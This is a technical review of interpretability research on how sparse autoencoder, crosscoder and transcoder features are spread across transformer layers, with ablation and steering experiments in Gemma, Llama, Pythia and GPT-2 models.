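Here x is the residual-stream vector after any one of the layers. A feature has the same decoder direction at every layer, but its strength can differ. Vectors from later layers are longer and would dominate an ordinary squared error, so the team standardised the inputs and divided each error by the variance of its input.

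Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which reads a token's vectors from all the layers at once:

f = ReLU(E₀x₀ + E₁x₁ + … + c)

x̂₀ = D₀f + d₀, x̂₁ = D₁f + d₁, and so on

Each layer has its own encoder and decoder, but all the layers share one list of feature strengths, f. A feature therefore has one strength per token and a separate decoder vector for each layer. The length of each vector shows how strongly the feature contributes at that layer.

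A multi-layer SAE, like Yun and colleagues' shared dictionary, identifies a feature by its direction, while a crosscoder identifies it by the tokens on which it fires. Suppose the direction for French is (0.6, 0.8) after layer 6 but (0.8, −0.6) after layer 7. A crosscoder can store both directions under one feature, while a multi-layer SAE needs two features. Now suppose a feature appears only at layer 2 on some tokens and only at layer 10 on others. One multi-layer SAE feature can represent this, but one crosscoder feature can't, because it contributes to the layers in the same proportions on every token. Lawson and colleagues also tried joint encoding at first, but dropped it because a single list of strengths for all layers can't show how a feature's activity changes between them.

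*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls a crosscoder acausal if it can read from any layer, since a later layer's vector can then help determine a feature at an earlier one. A cross-layer transcoder follows the order of the model's computation. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For layer 5, for example,

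predicted MLP output = D₀f₀ + D₁f₁ + … + D₅f₅ + d

where f₀ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer 0, and D₀ holds the vectors that those features add to layer 5's output. Anthropic's comparison of translated paragraphs used a dictionary of this kind.

Such dictionaries can make a computation much simpler to describe. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third and all three then persist. Over five layers, separate SAEs would have 13 features in total, while an ideal crosscoder would have three. They warn that the simpler description probably differs from what the model does. A direct link from layer 1 to layer 10 leaves out anything the layers in between did to maintain the feature. A cross-layer transcoder also doesn't capture what the attention layers compute.

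Two other designs use an ordinary SAE but give it only one layer's vector for each token. RouteSAE (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*) uses a small trained router to choose the layer. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) selects the layer whose vector has the largest estimated effect on the model's prediction.

| Design | What it reads for one token | Fixed for each feature | Free to vary |
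|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | Each layer's vector separately | Direction | Strength, by layer and token |
| Crosscoder | All layers' vectors together | Relative contribution to each layer | Direction, by layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The stream at each feature's own layer | Reading layer and relative contribution to later MLP outputs | Direction, by layer |
| RouteSAE | One layer's vector, chosen by a trained router | Direction | Layer, by token |
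| ScopeSAE | One layer's vector, chosen by its estimated effect on the prediction | Direction | Layer, by token |

### One feature at different layers on different tokens

Lawson and colleagues expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream carries information forward. They tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the stream had dimensions, and allowed 32 features to be active on each vector.

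For each feature and token, they divided the feature's strength at each layer by its total strength over all the layers. This gives a distribution over layer numbers, and the variance of that distribution shows how far the feature spreads. They then calculated two ratios from 10 million tokens:

pooled ratio = average variance of one feature over all its tokens / variance over all features and tokens

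single-token ratio = average variance of one feature on one token / average variance of one feature over all its tokens

The pooled ratio was between 54% and 88%, and it broadly rose with model size. The single-token ratio was only about 1% to 10%.

Suppose a feature fires only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 10 on another. Its mean layer is 6, so its pooled variance is ((2 − 6)² + (10 − 6)²) / 2 = 16. The variance on each token is 0, so the single-token ratio is 0 / 16 = 0%. If the feature had instead fired equally at layers 2 and 10 on both tokens, the pooled and single-token variances would both be 16, and the ratio would be 100%.

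A feature's pooled variance is its average single-token variance plus the variance of its mean layer across tokens. A single-token ratio of 1% to 10% therefore means that 90% to 99% of the pooled variance comes from features firing at different layers on different tokens.

In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over its depth, the total variance is about 11.9. The pooled ratios then correspond to a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3.2 layers for a typical feature. On a single token, the standard deviation would be between a quarter of a layer and one layer.

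A feature therefore often belongs to a given layer only for particular tokens. The feature in the example has a mean layer of 6 but never fires there. An SAE trained only at layer 10 could find it, but would miss half of the tokens on which it appears. Some features do fire at only one layer, especially in Llama 3.2 3B, where an unusually large share fired only at the first.

The underlying information may last for more than a layer or two despite the low single-token ratio. If a concept's direction rotates as it moves through the model, the multi-layer SAE has to represent it with a series of features, each active in only a few layers. A feature can also drop out of the 32 strongest while its direction is still present.

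Lawson and colleagues checked whether the dictionaries contained near-copies of the same feature for different layers. They found few pairs with similar decoder directions, compared with an artificial dictionary made of noisy copies. This result makes near-copies an unlikely explanation, but the check wouldn't detect copies of a feature whose direction had changed a lot between layers. A dictionary could also make the opposite error and treat different features as one, because two layers could use the same direction for different things.

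The pooled result also depends on the measure. Wider dictionaries had higher pooled ratios, but their features were active at fewer layers on average, and the entropy of their layer distributions tended to be lower. Multi-layer SAEs reconstructed the Pythia models' activations about as well as single-layer ones did. The layer profiles are least reliable for Gemma 2 2B, because replacing its activations with the reconstruction raised its prediction error by 1.48 nats, about twice the increase in any other model.

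To correct for directions that change with depth, the team used the tuned lens. This applies a separate translation to each layer's vector,

x′ = x + Wx + b

with W and b trained so that the translated vector gives nearly the same next-token prediction as the final layer. The team translated each vector before encoding it and reversed the translation after decoding. They expected features to spread over more layers. Instead, the pooled ratio fell to between 37% and 41%, while the single-token ratio rose.

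With the correction, features were concentrated in fewer layers overall, and a larger share of the remaining spread occurred within single tokens. Some of the rise in the single-token ratio may be automatic, because the correction reduced the pooled variance, which is the ratio's denominator. The basic pattern remained, but the tuned lens aligns layers by what they predict, so it may not align directions that carry other information.

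A cheaper design shares each dictionary among only a few layers. Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024), in *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*, trained one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers in Pythia-160M. They grouped the layers by the average angle between their vectors:

distance = arccos(cosine similarity of the two layers' vectors) / π

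They left out the last layer, which was far from all the others, and divided the remaining 11 into one to five groups. Reconstruction stayed close to that of separate SAEs even when one SAE covered all 11 layers. Human annotators found the features of the shared and separate SAEs about equally interpretable.

Ghilardi and colleagues conclude that adjacent layers share a common set of features. Good reconstruction alone doesn't show this, because a dictionary could also have different features for different layers. One group of layers worked nearly as well as five, so the boundaries between groups are weak evidence for separate stages of processing.

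### Features that change direction

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and plotted the decoder lengths of 50 randomly chosen features at each layer. For most features, the length peaked at one layer and was smaller on either side, dropping suddenly in some cases but often gradually. Many features kept a substantial length at most or all layers.

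The directions also drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong, though they were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict. This drift may help explain the low single-token ratio in the multi-layer SAEs, which can't represent a drifting direction with one feature.

The team also limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. As they widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss improved fairly steadily, with no obvious best width. This result fits the varied profiles in the plots and gives no sign that features span a typical number of layers.

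When a feature strengthens gradually from layer to layer, several layers could be computing it together, or one layer could be producing it and the next amplifying it. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling these apart would take more research, ideally by tracing the computation, and they describe all these results as preliminary.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing what a layer adds. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on that MLP's output, but let the encoder read only the stream. The features fell into three clear groups: those found only in the stream, only in the MLP's output, and in both. Features found only in the output may be ones the MLP has just computed. One of them fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and each of its strongest inputs fired on particular words of this kind.

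Features found both before and after the MLP had only weakly similar directions in the two places. The team suggests that MLPs pass on many features with the same content but a different direction. If so, matching features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions would count some of these as new.

The training penalty may make crosscoder features look more confined to one layer than they are. For each feature, it is

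penalty = strength × (decoder length at layer 0 + decoder length at layer 1 + …)

A feature with lengths of 3 and 4 at two layers adds 7 to the penalty per unit of strength, while a feature with a length of 5 at one layer adds 5, although the squared lengths total 25 for both. For researchers who don't need to find layer-specific features, Lindsey and colleagues suggest a different penalty, which would add 5 for either feature.

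Decoder length also doesn't show which layers a crosscoder uses to detect a feature. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this with crosscoders that covered eight points in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They replaced one layer's input with zeros at a time and measured the average relative change in each feature's strength. From these changes they calculated

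functional coherence = sum of the changes for all the layers / largest change

Functional coherence is 1 if a feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. In Pythia-410M, it averaged only about 2, while the same ratio calculated from decoder lengths averaged more than 7. A feature with a value of 2 can depend on more than two layers. For instance, changes of 80%, 40% and 20% for three layers and 4% for each of the other five add up to 160%, and dividing by the largest change, 80%, gives 2.

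Demou and colleagues see this as a failure to learn features that span layers, but the two ratios measure different things. Because neighbouring layers have similar vectors, an encoder may need only one or two of them to detect a feature that is present in all eight. The classification tests are stronger evidence of a problem, because crosscoder features did worse than single-layer SAE features in three of the four models.

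Their alternative ties the layers' weights together and hides each layer's input 5% of the time during training to discourage reliance on a single layer. This roughly doubled functional coherence. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for US states and cities depended on many layers and scored 6.9, while detectors for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0.

The change in training also made more features look abstract. GPT-4o-mini classed 405 of the ordinary crosscoder's features in Gemma 2 2B as semantic and 6,624 as surface patterns. With the new method, applied to the same layers of the same model, the counts were 3,319 and 4,153, so the semantic share rose from 6% to 44%.

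### Choosing one layer for each token

Shi and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both ran their main tests on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B and let their methods choose among layers 3 to 11 of its 16 layers. RouteSAE makes the choice as follows:

v = x₃ + x₄ + … + x₁₁

p = softmax(Wv)

SAE input = pₘxₘ, where m is the layer with the largest weight

The softmax function turns the router's nine scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and a TopK SAE together to reduce the squared error between the SAE's input and its reconstruction.

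The two teams got different results from this router. Shi and colleagues report that it put more weight on the shallowest and deepest of the nine layers than on those between. When Zeng and colleagues trained RouteSAE themselves, it assigned 99.4% of tokens to layer 3. They argue that the router tends to select whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct, regardless of its importance to the model.

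Both results could be right, because one team plotted weights and the other counted choices. If layer 3 always had a weight of 0.15 and layer 11 always had 0.14, the weights would look balanced but the router would choose layer 3 every time. The loss may even lead to such small differences, because halving the largest weight halves the SAE's input, which cuts the squared error to about a quarter if the reconstruction shrinks in proportion. Shi and colleagues also found that the weights depend on the dictionary's width and number of active features, so they aren't purely a property of Llama.

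The benefit of learned routing is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues found more than 4,000 interpretable features with RouteSAE and more than 3,000 with a TopK SAE at layer 11, but they sometimes found more than with RouteSAE when they used a version that gave every layer the same routing weight. In their rerun, Zeng and colleagues found 2,784 with RouteSAE and 2,916 with the TopK SAE.

ScopeSAE replaces the router with a gradient calculation. For each token and layer,

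score = g · x

where x is the layer's vector and g is the gradient of the next token's log probability, which shows how that probability responds to a small change in each number in x. The score estimates how far the log probability would fall if x became zero. For example, if x = (5, 4) and g = (0.2, −0.1), the score is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The layer with the highest score supplies the vector for a TopK SAE. The choices covered all nine layers, from 8% of tokens at layer 7 to 18% at layer 11.

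But a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and setting a whole vector to zero is a large one. When Zeng and colleagues actually set the vectors to zero, layer 3 had the largest effect on every token. They argue that this measures the damage to all the later layers rather than layer 3's own contribution. Removing only what each layer had added spread the effects more evenly across layers, closer to the spread of the gradient scores. Which layer counts as most relevant to a prediction therefore depends on how researchers define relevance.

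### Types of feature at the chosen layers

The examples from Shi and colleagues follow the usual order, from words to longer patterns. Their shallow, low-level features include one for units of weight, such as "pound" and "kilograms", and one for "Olympics" and "Olympian". Their deeper, high-level features include one for the pattern "more [X] than [Y]" and one for phrases such as "do my best" and "do all he could". These are selected examples, though. A router that nearly always chose layer 3 would also leave very few tokens for learning deep features.

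Zeng and colleagues instead counted the layers for 100 ScopeSAE features. GPT-4o sorted the features into four types, and the team recorded which layer the method had chosen for each feature's strongest examples:

| Type of feature | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| Concept shared by different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
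| Contextual or discourse pattern | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Token-level, syntactic or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |

Token-level and syntactic features tend to come from the middle and deep layers, while concepts and contextual patterns come mostly from shallow ones, which is nearly the reverse of the usual order. For a comparison feature, which fires on words such as "than" and "compared", all 64 examples came from layer 3. Shi and colleagues had placed a similar pattern in the deeper layers of the same model. For a feature that fires on day numbers in dates, 47 of the 49 examples came from layer 10.

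Zeng and colleagues don't regard the table as evidence against the usual view. Their method finds the layer where the prediction is most sensitive to the stream, which may differ from the layer where a type of feature is most common or where the model first computes it. The surface features in deep layers also fit Liu and Deng's finding that many late features promote particular tokens.

The percentages are less precise than they appear, because 87 of the 100 features drew all their examples from one layer, so the examples within a feature are far from independent. The contextual row is probably based on very few features. When the team compared GPT-4o's labels with human annotators' labels, GPT-4o had put only six of 100 features in that category.

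The figure of 87 out of 100 and the wide pooled spread in the multi-layer SAEs may not conflict, because they measure different things. Zeng and colleagues counted only each feature's strongest examples, with one layer per token, while Lawson and colleagues included weaker activity at every layer. A feature could have its strongest examples at one layer and still fire at others. ScopeSAE's dictionary may also have split largely into separate sets of features for separate layers, in which case the layers would share fewer features than its design suggests.

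### Lower prediction error than the original activations

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction normally makes the model's predictions worse, but ScopeSAE's reconstruction improved them. At 64 active features, the average prediction error fell by 0.20 nats with ScopeSAE, whereas it rose by 0.10 with a TopK SAE at layer 11 and by 0.11 with RouteSAE.

ScopeSAE's main version has an unusual advantage because it uses the actual next token to choose the layer, even during evaluation. The vector it encodes comes from an ordinary forward pass and depends only on earlier text, but the choice of layer could still reveal something about the next token. In principle, a choice among nine layers can convey up to ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, far more than the improvement.

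Zeng and colleagues tested whether the improvement depends on the real next token by retraining ScopeSAE with the model's own most likely next token instead. The error still fell by 0.206 nats, so the real token isn't required. They also used ScopeSAE's selection rule to choose among separately trained single-layer SAEs. The error then rose by 0.081 nats, so choosing the layer this way isn't enough to produce the improvement.

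With layers chosen by the predicted token, the error fell by 0.469 nats when the model's top prediction was correct and rose by 0.167 nats when it was wrong. The reconstruction seems to make the model more confident in the token it already favours. This helps on average because the top prediction was correct about 59% of the time, a share inferred from the figures.

The lower error also doesn't make ScopeSAE a more accurate description of the model, because it depended on departing from the model's own behaviour. ScopeSAE's reconstructions changed the model's output probabilities much more than those of the TopK SAE or RouteSAE, though less than those of an older ReLU SAE. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 495 for ScopeSAE, 109 for the TopK SAE, 83 for RouteSAE and 651 for the ReLU SAE. When Zeng and colleagues retrained ScopeSAE's decoder to stay closer to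 the original predictions, the divergence fell to 98, but ScopeSAE then raised the error by 0.07 nats instead of lowering it.

The test with predicted tokens covered the prediction error, the number of interpretable features and how much the features overlapped. The table of feature types comes from the main version, so its layers are those where the stream most affected the probability of the correct next token. That token was often not the model's top prediction.

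## Interventions on features at different depths

Finding a feature at a layer doesn't prove that the model uses it there, so researchers delete or strengthen the feature and see how the later layers and the output change. In Gemma models, deleting a feature for a single word lowers that word's score most when the deletion is made in the later layers, probably partly because those layers are closer to the output. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't show the same pattern. In steering experiments, the best depth varies with the concept and the model.

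### Readable but unused features

The residual stream can keep information long after the last layer that uses it. If layer 4 computes a feature and only layer 6 uses it, an SAE at layer 20 may still find it. Token position also matters, because the last layer's output at a token affects only the model's prediction at that token. In "The men that the dog bites", a plural feature on "men" after the last layer can't influence the next verb, even if the feature fires clearly.

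*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects changed the model's answer, although simple classifiers recovered little about the count from them. At the final layer, the classifiers could read the count from these vectors, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

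The scores that researchers use to choose SAE features can also be misleading. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared one such score with the effect of steering the features it ranked highest. The score was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect, and it had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases.

### Deleting and adding a feature

To ablate a feature at one layer, researchers subtract its contribution from the layer's vector x:

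x′ = x − f d

Here f is the feature's strength on the token and d is its decoder direction. The model then continues from x′, and the researchers calculate

effect on a token = its score after ablation − its score before ablation

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the stream after layer 7 is (5, 4), and the French feature has a strength of 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablating the feature subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) from the stream, which leaves only the verb part, (2, 0). To measure the effect on later layers, researchers compare those layers' vectors with and without the ablation, often using the logit lens.

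Steering adds the direction instead, with a coefficient α that the researchers choose:

x′ = x + α d

Ablation deletes a feature in texts where it fires, to test whether the model depends on it. Steering adds a feature, even in texts where the model wouldn't normally activate it, to test whether that is enough to change the output. The two tests can give different results, as they did for Solinsky and Pakhomov's unused plural-verb feature. If two features carry the same information, deleting one may not change the output, even though adding either one would.

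An intervention can also change the output by damaging the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablates SAE features at layer 20 and guards against this by counting a result only if the model still answers "True" or "False". Ablating the features that affected its answers shifted the next-token predictions by 0.11 nats on average, while ablating random features left them almost unchanged.

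### Features for single words

Cho and colleagues studied 3.9 million features from six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama. They grouped the SAEs into three families. The first combines Bloom's SAEs with the Gemma Scope sets, the second is Llama Scope, and the third is a community set for two of the Gemma models. The community set uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch instead of per token.

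They focused on features that respond to a single word, because it is clear which token's score should fall when such a feature is gone. To find them in GPT-2 small, they took the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly and applied three tests:

- **Gap:** the second-highest strength is at least 30% below the highest.
- **Purity:** at least 60% of the 20 tokens are forms of the same word.
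- **Complete word:** the top token is a whole word, not a fragment.

One feature that passed fires on "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". Only 364 of GPT-2 small's 295,000 features passed, and 331 of them (91%) were at layer 0. Bloom's layer 0 SAE reads a stream that holds only the token's identity and position, so there is little else for its features to represent.

In Gemma 2 2B, single-word features were spread much more evenly, with only 3% at layer 0 and no more than 6% at any layer. But Cho and colleagues used a different test here, based on how closely each decoder direction matches the embeddings of particular tokens. A feature passes only if its gap, now measured in cosine similarity, is in the top 1% for its layer. This rule partly explains the even spread, because it limits each layer of Gemma Scope to about 164 features, and layers 1 to 3 came close to that limit.

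The sharp break between layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 small also appears in Gemma 2 2B. To measure it, Cho and colleagues counted the features with no close match at the next layer. They also compared the 50 main axes of the decoder directions in neighbouring layers, using a measure that is 1 if the axes span the same space and 0 if the two spaces are perpendicular:

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
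| Features without a match, layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Features without a match, layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Alignment of main axes, layer 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Alignment of main axes, layer 1 to 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Average alignment from layer 5 onwards | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The break is much clearer in GPT-2 small, where alignment stays high afterward. The two breaks also occur at different stages of processing, because Bloom's SAEs are numbered differently. The step spans layer 0 in his set, where tokens first exchange information through attention, and layer 1 in Gemma Scope.

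Single-word features also differ geometrically from other features. At layer 0 of GPT-2 small, their decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.103 with each other, compared with 0.022 for other features. Cho and colleagues describe this as 4.7 times tighter clustering, although most pairs are still nearly perpendicular. Single-word features were also closer to their top token's embedding, with an average similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other features, and were more likely to keep their direction at layer 1.

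### Damage from early and late deletions

For the ablation tests, Cho and colleagues used the embedding-based method in every model. They ran 4,096 passages of web text through each model, deleted one feature at a time wherever it fired, and averaged the change in its token's score. As controls, they deleted other features from the same SAE, which had a similar average strength but weren't specific to a single word.

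At 178 of the 208 layers tested, deleting single-word features lowered their tokens' scores significantly more than deleting the controls did, after correction for the number of tests. The 208 layers came from seven combinations of model and SAE family. The result held at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, but at only 9 of the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B with Gemma Scope SAEs.

Many of the individual effects were small. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the median fall was 0.0024. Across all models, the average fall was 0.52 for numbers, 0.22 for function words and 0.06 for content nouns.

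The averages for Gemma 2 2B show how the damage changes with depth:

| SAEs | Fall in token's score, first quarter of layers | Fall in token's score, last quarter | Disruption of later layers, first quarter | Disruption of later layers, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.020 | 0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| BatchTopK | 0.006 | 0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |

Cho and colleagues found that deleting features in late layers lowered the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as deleting features in early layers. Early deletions had a larger effect on the layers after them, where the total change in logit-lens readings was 7 to 16 times that caused by late deletions. They conclude that early features work through the layers that follow, while late features shape the output directly.

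Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit this pattern. The average fall was largest at layer 1, at 1.83. It stayed between about 0.4 and 1.0 from layer 2 to layer 24, and was 0.11 at layer 30.

### Distance from the output

A late feature has fewer layers between it and the output, so the damage in Gemma might grow with depth even if the late layers didn't specialise in anything. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives an approximation for small changes that helps to separate the causes:

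change in output scores ≈ α J d

The matrix J describes how each output score responds to a small change in the stream at that layer, so it includes the effect of every later layer. For an ablation, α is −f. The damage can therefore grow because the features are stronger, their directions are better aligned with the output, or the remaining layers weaken the change less. Features tend to be stronger in late layers, where the vectors are longer.

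The choice of score may contribute to the rise. When an early feature fires on "Manhattan", the test measures the model's score for a second "Manhattan" immediately after the first. The model may be using the feature for something else, such as predicting "Bridge" or "skyline". Late features are more likely to fire where the model is about to output their token, so the test suits them better.

Distance can also explain much of the opposite trend in disruption. In a 26-layer model, the layers in the first quarter have about 22 layers after them on average, and those in the last quarter have about three. Even if a deletion changed each later layer by the same amount, the total change would be about seven times as large for early deletions. The Gemma Scope ratio is almost the same, and only the BatchTopK ratio of 16 is clearly higher.

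Deleting control features of similar strength had almost no effect on the token's score, so late layers aren't so fragile that any deletion would lower it. Deleting single-word features lowered the score more than deleting controls even among the quarter of features with the weakest activations, so the effect isn't limited to strongly active features.

Another control deals with direction. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding should lower that token's score almost automatically. Cho and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the other features whose directions were closest to the token's embedding:

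| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | Change from deleting single-word features | Change from deleting the closest other features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| 12 | −0.012 | +0.005 |
| 18 | −0.140 | +0.007 |
| 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |

The difference was significant at every layer except 6, and the rise with depth remained. But good matches were scarce, and the controls' cosine similarity was typically off by 0.18. In Llama, the closest controls at layer 1 lowered the score by 1.3, compared with 1.9 for the single-word features, so much of that early peak may come from the direction alone.

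Both controls compare features within a layer. They show that single-word features matter more to their tokens than other features do, but they don't show how much damage the same deletion would do at a different depth.

If distance were the only cause, the damage should be greatest at the last layer. In Gemma 2 9B, however, it peaks at 0.616 at layer 39 and falls to 0.219 at layer 41, the last layer. The Llama results are also evidence against distance as the only cause, because they show no general rise.

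*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), which doesn't use SAE features, applied the same kinds of intervention at about 12% and 70% depth in ten models. One of these interventions changed the next token in 65% of cases at the earlier depth and 83% at the later one, as one would expect if the remaining layers absorb part of a change.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) made corrections of equal length at six layers, which removes the problem of longer vectors in late layers. The average improvement was 0.023 at layer 40, peaked at 0.465 at layer 54, and was 0.417 at layer 56. The peak before the last tested layer suggests that distance isn't the only factor, although the direction of the correction also differed between layers.

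### The same word in different SAEs

The damage from deleting a feature also depends on which SAE it comes from. Cho and colleagues used the logit lens at the layer of the deletion to measure how far the token had fallen in the ranking. They counted a token as recovered if its rank number was at most double what it was before the deletion. Tokens recovered for 62% to 71% of features in Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, compared with 96% to 98% for Llama Scope. Deletions also disrupted at least one later layer for 92% to 100% of the starting layers with Gemma Scope and BatchTopK, but for only 31% to 34% with Llama Scope.

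Cho and colleagues interpret this as redundancy: other Llama Scope features still point to the same token. But the study only used Llama Scope on Llama-based models, so the cause could be the model. The method chose features that resemble the token's embedding, but Llama scores tokens with a separate matrix, so removing those features may have little effect on the ranking. Redundancy is also hard to reconcile with the final scores, because the median fall in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.37, was by far the largest of the seven combinations.

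Comparisons within one model are more reliable. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in which Gemma Scope and BatchTopK both had a feature for the same token at the same layer of a Gemma model. Deleting the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope feature. The gap was much wider in layers 0 to 18, at 324 places against 112, but the results converged in later layers. The choice of SAE therefore partly determines how steeply the damage changes with depth.

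The sparsity rule alone doesn't explain the gap. In a comparison of 142 tokens at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of equal width, JumpReLU features did more damage than TopK features. But when the number of active features fell from 100 to 25 per token, the average damage at this layer rose from 0.036 to 0.152 for TopK, while for JumpReLU it stayed near 0.04 at every level tested.

The effect of deleting a feature depends more on the choice of SAE for some words than for others. Deletions disrupted roughly the same number of later layers with both SAE families in 93% of cases for code and maths terms, but in only 29% of cases for function words. At layer 22, deleting the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered its score by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

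### Features that track inputs and features that drive outputs

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and gave each feature two scores. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the logit lens gives for the feature's decoder direction.

To compute a feature's input score, Arad and colleagues took up to 100 passages where the feature fired and noted the token with the strongest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are among the 20 tokens the logit lens gives for the feature.

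The output score covers what the feature does. They amplified the feature while the model read the prompt "In my experience," and found which of the 20 tokens ranked highest as the next word. For that token they calculated

p × (1 − r / V)

where p is its probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this value caused by the amplification.

In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Between those depths, both scores were low. One layer 8 feature of Gemma 2 2B that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and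 steering with it produced fluent text about hair.

Some features have high scores of both kinds. One feature in layer 18 fires on "contact", and amplifying it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. The feature seems to detect a word and promote what often follows it.

These results also depend on a feature's distance from the output. The logit lens assumes that later layers don't change a feature's direction, which is a better assumption near the output. A feature that changes the output by activating several others in later layers could have a large effect and still get a low output score. The score therefore measures direct influence on a known set of tokens.

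Depth explains only some of the differences between features, though. When Arad and colleagues looked only at features from the later layers, the steered texts contained about 0.8 of a feature's 20 tokens on average. Keeping only the features with the highest output scores raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4.

They also tested Gemma 2 9B on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for its use of the concept, its fluency and how well it follows instructions:

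| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The later layer (31) did better without the filter, but the middle layer (20) did better with it. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over the benchmark's published SAE results. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the gain was 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Prompting still did much better than SAEs at either layer.

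### Steering one concept at several layers

Researchers have steered a model's output language at more depths than any other concept. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), Chou, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 English sentences with their translations into Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French. At every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they found the features whose average strength differed most between English and each other language. They then added this difference to a feature's strength while the model continued an English text.

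Chou and colleagues switched the output to the target language in up to 90% of cases by changing one feature at one layer, and the method worked best in the middle to late layers. This fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that Gemma 3 4B did not settle on a particular non-English language until layer 24 of 34. Chou and colleagues measured the added amount separately at each layer, so the longer vectors in late layers affect their result less than they would with a fixed coefficient.

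*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a way to predict the best layer in advance. For each layer, the researchers calculated a vector for each language, equal to its average SAE activations minus the average for the other languages. They then measured how much the language vectors had in common:

shared part = largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix / sum of its eigenvalues

The shared part is 1 if all the language vectors are perfectly correlated, and about 0.05 if 21 languages have nothing in common. The researchers chose layers where it is close to one half. They argue that the model has too little language-specific information to steer in layers where the shared part is larger, and can't recover the quality of its text in layers where the shared part is smaller. In translation and summarisation tests with Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, this rule gave a more stable balance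 between writing in the right language and preserving quality.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers without SAEs, found that the best layer to steer varied with the model, the pair of languages and which of the two the model was being switched to. Removing the language direction did not completely erase the language, so the model must also represent it in other ways.

Refusal gives a different depth profile. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, selected features that fire more on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then added each one with coefficients of up to 20. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the share of refusals by 10 percentage points:

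| Model | Layer | Depth | Features that never reached the target | Average coefficient for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 77% | 12% | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | 27% | 3.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | 3% | 4.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 86% | 46% | 4.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 47% | 0% | 6.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 72% | 0% | 6.71 |

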